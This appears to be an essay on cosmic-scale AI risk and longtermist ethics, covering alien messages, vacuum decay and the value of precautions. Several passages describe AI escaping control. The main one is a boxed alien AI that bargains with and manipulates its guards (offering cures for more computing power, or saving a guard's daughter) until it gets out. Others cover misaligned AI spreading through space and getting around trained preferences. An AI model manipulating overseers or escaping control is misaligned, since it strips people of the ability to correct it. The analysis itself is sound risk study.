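Ellery also describes a reason to send destructive probes deliberately. If two civilisations meet once and know nothing about each other, each may do better by striking first, whatever the other does. This reasoning assumes that nobody retaliates after the first strike. An attacker could not be sure that its victim had no hidden bases, or that nobody more powerful was watching, and either possibility would give it a reason to hold back.

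Contact could also be friendlier. Ellery suggests that a probe that once used materials from our solar system might have buried something on the Moon in return, perhaps a machine able to build almost anything. Whoever found it would have to decide whether to switch on a device they did not understand.

### Could a message be dangerous?

A message would raise the same problem and take far fewer resources to send than a probe. The astronomer Fred Hoyle used the idea in *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC series. In Supercluster's summary, scientists receive instructions from the Andromeda Galaxy for building a computer, which then tries to take over humanity.

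Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody could be certain a message from another civilisation was safe. People could print a simple picture and study it on paper, so only its meaning could do harm. A long message full of diagrams and equations would need a computer. If the senders had compressed it to save time, readers would have to run the senders' own program to unpack it.

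The obvious precaution is to run the program on an isolated computer. Hippke and Learned imagine one on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. In their scenario, the message contains an AI that offers to answer questions about a galactic library. Running it would be pointless without talking to it, and talking lets it bargain. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power. The cure might be a design for tiny machines that nobody understands. It might tell a guard that it can save his dying daughter. If news got out, people might campaign for its release, or worship it. Hippke and Learned conclude that if there is some chance of escape in every period, the AI will eventually get out.

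That conclusion holds only if people keep the computer running indefinitely. If the chance of escape were 1 per cent a year and they destroyed the machine after ten years, the total chance of escape would be a little under 10 per cent. That is still far too high for an AI that might kill everyone, so the main argument still holds.

Despite their warning, Hippke and Learned say that the risk from reading an alien message is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives. Cosmos' *Don't open ET communications, researchers say* mocks this as an illogical change of mind, but people often reasonably accept small risks for large benefits. However, Hippke and Learned do not say how small the risk is. By their own account, a hostile AI would eventually escape from any prison, so the risk is small only if hostile messages are rare.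 They think these may be rare, but nobody has any messages to count. Hostile messages could also be common, because civilisations that want to expand may have more transmitters than those that prefer to stay at home.

Having experts screen alien messages would probably not help much. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Could a single alien message destroy us?* argues that very few messages would be both sophisticated enough to kill us and crude enough for a panel of experts to spot, so a panel would mostly delay useful discoveries. The same reasoning could also support not running complex messages at all. That would be difficult if the signal kept repeating, because amateurs could record it with their own telescopes and somebody would probably run it.

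The best reason to doubt the danger is that a hostile AI sending messages to other civilisations would need its victims' help. It would not know what computers they had, or whether they had any, so it would have to teach them to build one and persuade them to switch it on. Someone would also have to be listening. If Garrett is right that the Galaxy has only one or two civilisations at a time, nearly every message would arrive where nobody could read it. The AI might have to transmit for millions of years to find one victim, although it could do so if transmitting used few of its resources.

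### A disaster in space itself

An AI might also do harm through physics, and the best-known possibility is vacuum decay. In physics, a vacuum is the state of space with no particles in it. Our vacuum may not have the lowest possible energy, just as a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside is not at the bottom of the hill. If a tiny region of space dropped into a lower-energy state, the change could spread. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* describes such a region as a bubble that grows at practically the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Atoms as we know them probably could not exist inside it.

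A bubble of vacuum decay would expand at almost the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. It would destroy machines as well as people, and copies of a civilisation on other planets would survive only if they were too far away for the bubble ever to reach. If an AI on Earth started one today, the expansion of space would confine it to what Ord calls the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach, which contains about 20 billion galaxies.

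Measurements of known particles suggest that our vacuum might be unstable in this way, but would probably last vastly longer than the universe has existed. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* arrives at a much higher natural rate, at least one chance in 96 billion a year. This rate comes from an assumption rather than a measurement. To avoid an awkward consequence of a theory, the paper requires the universe to decay before random fluctuations could produce an infinite number of observers.

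Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years does not show that such disasters are rare, because nobody is left to observe the places that were destroyed. They use Earth's late formation instead. If such disasters struck each region of space once every billion years on average, a region's chance of surviving for t billion years would be e^(−t), so a species that evolved four billion years before us would have been about 55 times as likely to find its region intact. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early. Because Earth formed late, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years.

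*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* finds a mistake in Tegmark and Bostrom's use of that date to limit the rate of planetary catastrophes. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first 4.5 billion years as one that formed early, so the rate cannot be inferred from when Earth formed. The argument works only for disasters that also stop new planets from forming, as vacuum decay would. But Tegmark and Bostrom also considered hostile robots that settle space, and these would presumably take existing planets rather than wait for new ones to form. Their limit is therefore of little use for judging the danger from an expanding AI.

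Even for vacuum decay, the limit is a poor guide to what somebody might do deliberately, because it concerns disasters that come from outside. Particles from space have been colliding violently for billions of years, which is good evidence that similar collisions in a laboratory are safe, but not that it would be safe to build a machine that created conditions that had never occurred in nature. The limit would cover a bubble started by aliens, since that too would come from outside. But if there have been very few civilisations, the lack of such bubbles may only mean that hardly anyone has ever been able to make one.

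Nobody knows how to cause vacuum decay, and most AI systems would have no reason to try, because it would destroy them and whatever they wanted to achieve. The danger would come from an AI that wanted everything to end, threatened to cause vacuum decay to get its way, or caused it by accident in an experiment.

### What might we owe to other civilisations?

In a 2024 paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues that people who build superintelligence may have to consider more than their own planet. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the most influence over the universe as a whole, which might include advanced civilisations or AI systems elsewhere. Their preferences and agreements might amount to a set of norms. He thinks we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build AI that respects those norms, and that insisting on our own norms everywhere could be arrogant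 and unwise.

The simplest objection is that we have no evidence of any such beings. We can imagine a host that wants us to fill the Galaxy as easily as one that wants us to stay at home, and we cannot obey both. A powerful host might also have terrible norms, which we might have prudential but not moral reasons to obey.

Some rules are less arbitrary, because almost any civilisation would want others to follow them. Hardly anyone would want a stranger's machines to dismantle their planets or a stranger's program to take over their computers. Hippke and Learned suggest one such rule for our own broadcasts, to send pictures, music and plain text but never code. Another would be to look for life before using a planet. Little might be lost by this even if there were nobody to find, since by Ord's figures a civilisation that searched for ten million years would lose about 0.2 per cent of the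 galaxies in reach. Giving up half of those galaxies to please an unknown host would be a much greater sacrifice, so it would be reasonable to ask first for some sign that the host existed.

An AI that had escaped its makers' control would probably follow none of these rules. If other civilisations are within reach, our most important duty to them is to keep control of the AI we build.

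## Does the wider danger change what should be done?

An AI catastrophe could kill everyone alive, which is reason enough to try to prevent one. People who also care about the long future of civilisation think far more is at stake, and some of them would choose different precautions.

### How much is at stake

Bostrom measures the cost of an existential catastrophe by the lives that it would prevent. He gives three estimates.

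| Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| 10^16 human lives | People stay on Earth, which supports a billion of them at a time for another billion years |
| 10^34 years of human life | Biological humans settle the part of the universe they can reach |
| 10^54 years of experience | Most future minds are human brains emulated on computers |

The second figure is what ten million billion Earths would provide, and the third is equivalent to about 10^52 lives of ordinary length. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes that most lives are good, that their value can be added up, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Even on the smallest estimate, reducing the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 10^16 × 10^−8 lives, or a hundred million.

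Bostrom draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second war would destroy the rest of history. AI adds a case he did not consider, in which everyone dies but industry and science continue.

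Bostrom uses these numbers to derive a rule he calls "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people trying to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

The largest estimate, 10^54, counts minds that run on computers, which a machine successor might also create. Anyone who uses this estimate to argue against replacement by machines therefore can't assume that a future without biological humans would be worthless.

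### Total loss and replacement compared

A simple model shows when replacement would be worse than the end of all civilisation on Earth. Let V be the value that Earth's civilisation would create, if things went well, from the resources it can reach.

If that civilisation ends, machines included, another one may eventually use a share a of those resources. Let q be how well it uses them, compared with how well ours would have. The other civilisation then creates aqV, and the loss is

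V(1 − aq).

If a machine successor spreads instead, it takes the resources before anyone else can. Let m be the share of V that it achieves. The loss is then

V(1 − m).

Replacement is worse whenever m is smaller than aq. The figures below are invented.

| Case | a | q | m | Cost of total loss | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly worthless successor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7V | 0.9V |
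| The same, with no other civilisations | 0 | – | 0.1 | V | 0.9V |
| Good successor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7V | 0.2V |
| Suffering successor | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.7V | 1.5V |

A nearly worthless successor can be worse than total collapse, but only if there are other civilisations that would have made better use of the resources it consumes. A successor that stayed on Earth would leave them nearly everything, so it would be about as bad as total collapse.

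The value of q depends partly on how general the danger from AI is. If most civilisations lose control of their AI, another civilisation's runaway AI would probably take the resources we left behind. So the more general the danger, the less we can count on other civilisations to make up for our failure.

The model also shows a weakness in maxipok. The rule sorts outcomes into those that are OK and those that are not, but a successor might be worth a tenth of V, half of it or nearly all of it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that the rule works only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. In one of its examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarianism would make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. The expected value is 99 per cent of the best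 outcome without the world government and 95 per cent with it. The world government is still the better choice under maxipok, because only the risk of catastrophe counts.

### Would others replace our contribution?

In a series of posts that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché tries to estimate how much would be lost if humanity never spread through space. His best guess is that other civilisations would eventually take at least 84 per cent of the resources ours would have used. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming*, he assumes they would use them 90 per cent as well as we would. On these figures, others would replace about 75 per cent of our contribution.

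Riché compares average civilisations, and the human average includes futures that go badly, whereas V is the value of a human future that goes well. In his optimistic scenario, humanity has an even chance of aligning its AI, and a misaligned AI has an even chance of spreading. Two-thirds of the human civilisations that spread would therefore have aligned AI. If the same is true of aliens, q is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. With a at 0.84, total loss removes about half of V. Riché assumes that a misaligned AI would create nothing of value, so its expansion would remove all of V.

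This changes which precautions seem most useful. Preventing a nuclear war or an engineered plague from wiping out humanity would have only a quarter of the long-term value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. Stopping a misaligned AI from leaving Earth becomes valuable, whereas it would achieve nothing in an otherwise empty universe. In the optimistic scenario, under Riché's equations, a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance that misaligned AI spreads is worth three times as much as an equal increase in the chance that humanity spreads.

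The 84 per cent figure depends on evidential decision theory, which is disputed. In a large enough universe, there may be exact copies of us on other planets. Under this theory, we should treat our choice as evidence of what our copies choose, and so give more weight to possible universes that contain many of them. Those universes also tend to have more civilisations of other kinds. Someone who counts only what a decision causes would expect others to take much less, at most half on Riché's preferred model and under 1 per cent on a more cautious one. Ord, whom Riché quotes, thinks we are more likely to be alone in the region we could affect.

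The estimate of q is even less secure. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché argues that we know so little about how a civilisation's origins shape its distant future that we should assume others would do about as well as us unless humanity is very unusual. People may be more compassionate than most animals, but they have committed genocide and built factory farms. Our ignorance is a good reason not to assume that humans are better than aliens, but it doesn't justify confidence that the two are within 10 per cent of each other.

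### Will the future last long enough?

Civilisation may not last long enough to create anything like Bostrom's numbers. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, supposes that every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future beyond this century's danger is then

v(1 − r)/r.

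This comes to only four centuries' worth of human life if r is 20 per cent, but 999 centuries' worth if r is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f. Their chance of survival rises by fr, and surviving is worth v/r, so the reduction is worth fv. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. This is surprising because people who think the risk is very high usually take that as a reason to spend more on reducing it.

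In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's smallest estimate. Even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years requires keeping the risk per century below about two in a million. A reduction in risk that looks tiny over a billion years may therefore be far more than one generation can achieve.

Removing one danger also does less good if others remain. Thorstad re-examines an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of reducing the risk from biological disasters by 1 per cent. On their most favourable figures, spending $250 billion would save years of life at a cost of $0.125 to $5 each. If humanity also faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century, the cost rises to $50 to $200 per year of life. Thorstad puts the cost for the best health charities at about $100.

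The long future regains its value if the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the high risk lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive that period anyway.

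*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that we should give some credence to a future in which the risk becomes almost zero. A 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to one in ten million after two centuries is enough by itself to make the reduction worth about 1,600 centuries. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or space settlement will lower the risk that much. But he leaves out the argument that AI might do it, which is the most important one to settle here.

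None of this changes how total loss and replacement rank if a short future reduces the value of every outcome in the same proportion. It does matter if machines would last much longer than people, because a successor that created only a little value each century might still create more in total than a human civilisation that died out after a thousand years. If the successor were full of suffering, lasting longer would make the outcome worse.

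### Do future lives count?

On many person-affecting views, Bostrom's numbers are irrelevant because people who never exist lose nothing. As Steele (2022) states the objection, the mathematics rests on a mistake, since extra lives do not in themselves make the world better. The philosopher John Broome calls this view the "intuition of neutrality", and *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction* notes that many philosophers share it with the general public.

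*Puzzles for everyone* replies that, if neutrality is true, a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for the people now alive could make up for the end of everything afterwards. Many readers will find this harder to believe than the idea that happy lives add some value. Still, doubts about neutrality don't show that 10^16 future lives matter 10^16 times as much as one.

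Most people who accept neutrality also think creating a miserable life makes things worse. *The asymmetry and the far future* argues that this combination puts them under pressure to care a great deal about the distant future, because it might contain enormous suffering. In the model, they would ignore the good lives in V but count the bad ones in m, so they would have a very strong long-term reason to fear a successor that suffers but none to fear an empty planet. Someone can therefore reject Bostrom's numbers and still think it matters what machines do after we are gone.

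### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Bostrom's largest estimate can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. He calculates that even if the estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives. Someone who reasons this way might give up a guaranteed benefit to millions of people for a tiny chance of helping the distant future, a problem philosophers call "fanaticism".

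One remedy is to limit how good the future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a hundred billion people living freely and very happily, and suggests that nobody should trade this for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. But a limit on how bad things can be is hard to believe, since torturing ten times as many people seems about ten times as bad. If only the good has a limit, the worst possible use of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach could outweigh the best by more than 10^22 to one. A tiny chance of that outcome would then make extinction preferable to survival, which is as fanatical as the view the limit was supposed to correct.

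Precautions are easier to defend when they do not depend on minute probabilities. If a group of governments could make AI one percentage point less likely to kill everyone, the expected benefit would be about 80 million lives among people already alive. Saving someone from malaria with bed nets costs roughly $5,000. At that price per life, the reduction in risk would be worth $400 billion, without counting anyone in the future. The worry about fanaticism is more serious when the purpose of a sacrifice is to protect aliens, who may not exist, from an AI that nobody has built.

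### Does the distant future distract from present harm?

An essay published by Common Dreams (2021) warns that judging everything by humanity's long future can make today's problems seem negligible and almost any action seem justified. It notes that Lenin and Stalin defended their crimes by appealing to a communist future Marx had described. *Democratising Risk* similarly asks how researchers who study catastrophes can prevent others from using those catastrophes to justify dangerous actions.

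The model above makes this fear reasonable. Someone who was sure that m was smaller than aq might conclude that wrecking industrial society would be better than letting a misaligned AI escape. But a, q and m are guesses, and if there are no other civilisations, the ranking reverses for any successor of positive value. Deliberately causing a collapse would also certainly kill billions of people. Anyone can try to prevent both outcomes without doing this kind of harm.

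Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from lost jobs and false information. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that guests disagreed about extinction mainly because they had different beliefs about cause and effect and about what is likely to happen. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests on one podcast do not represent everyone, but the finding suggests that better evidence about AI could do more to settle the argument than agreement about the distant future.

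### Which precautions the wider view favours

The wider view adds most where people alive today have little to lose. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* describes a model in which policymakers divide a fixed budget among several risks so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good by their own standards. If they count only people now alive, a disaster that kills 1 per cent of people but permanently reduces the future population by a quarter seems a hundred times less serious than extinction, so they would stop spending on it much sooner. To someone who counts all future lives, the same disaster seems only about four times less serious than extinction. By that person's standard, an extra dollar would do 25 times as much good preventing this disaster as preventing extinction.

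In practice, governments do not divide their money this carefully. Ord writes that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe, so there is probably still a great deal to do just for the sake of people alive today.

| Proposal | People alive today | Against total loss | Against a bad machine successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or regulate AI | Safer, but they wait longer for its benefits | Helps | Helps |
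| Make AI safe | Much safer | Helps | Helps |
| Settle other planets | Helps very few | Helps against some disasters | Helps little |
| Prepare for recovery | Helps survivors | Helps | Does not help |
| Use AI against other dangers | Safer, if people keep control | Helps, if people keep control | Could help or harm |

Slowing AI down would delay its benefits to people alive today. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean about 150 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by about two percentage points to be justified. If we also count the future of a civilisation that might last a billion years, a much smaller reduction would be enough, which favours waiting longer unless other dangers are too great.

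Garrett calls for urgent international regulation of AI, though he doubts that it can work. Even partial rules could give people more time to make AI safer. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and warns against letting one company or country dominate AI. These measures would protect people alive today from a dictator and keep the distant future open.

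Both points of view most strongly support work on making AI safe, because an AI that people can correct need not kill or replace them. On the wider view, it also matters what happens if that work fails. Riché describes a "Plan B" in which developers train early AI systems to prefer not to settle space. If the systems later proved safe, developers could remove the preference. If one escaped control, the preference might still keep it from settling space.

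This is worth studying, but it has two serious problems. Developers who could reliably give an AI that preference could presumably also teach it not to kill people, which would do much more good. And space contains matter and energy that would help with almost any goal, so a capable AI would have a strong reason to get around the preference. Training an AI not to value its own survival might make it easier to switch off, but if it destroyed its makers anyway, it would have less reason to keep itself running, which would make total loss more likely.

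Garrett also recommends settling other planets, but that would offer little protection against an AI able to reach them. Thorstad points out that settlement would mainly help against natural disasters. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in ten thousand from natural disasters, compared with one in six from all causes. Because very few people alive today could move to Mars, the case for settlement rests mostly on its long-term benefits.

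The wider view supports preparing for recovery, for example by storing seeds, tools and printed manuals, much more strongly than concern for the living does. The difference between Parfit's two wars is small to someone who counts only living people, but enormous to someone who counts the future. But a civilisation that recovered would probably build AI again. In the first case in the model, rebuilding is worth 0.7V if the new civilisation is certain to succeed. If it has an even chance of succeeding and otherwise produces the same nearly worthless successor, its expected value is 0.5 × V + 0.5 × 0.1V, or 0.55V. Since other civilisations would have created 0.3V anyway, rebuilding then adds only 0.25V. Stored manuals would do more good if some explained what went wrong with AI.

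Using AI against other dangers could save lives soon. An AI that finds a new virus in wastewater or helps design a vaccine doesn't have to make long-term plans or run factories by itself, so people can get much of the benefit without building a superintelligence. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to protect people from persuasion by other AIs, much as filters block spam. Yampolskiy doubts that any defence can last forever, and compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

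Protective technology can also be dangerous. Thorstad notes that a machine able to push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it, and that some people who worry about extinction therefore oppose building one. AI poses the same problem on a larger scale. An AI able to control every other danger for millions of years might make Bostrom's numbers achievable. But it would need so much power that people might never be able to correct it if its goals were wrong.
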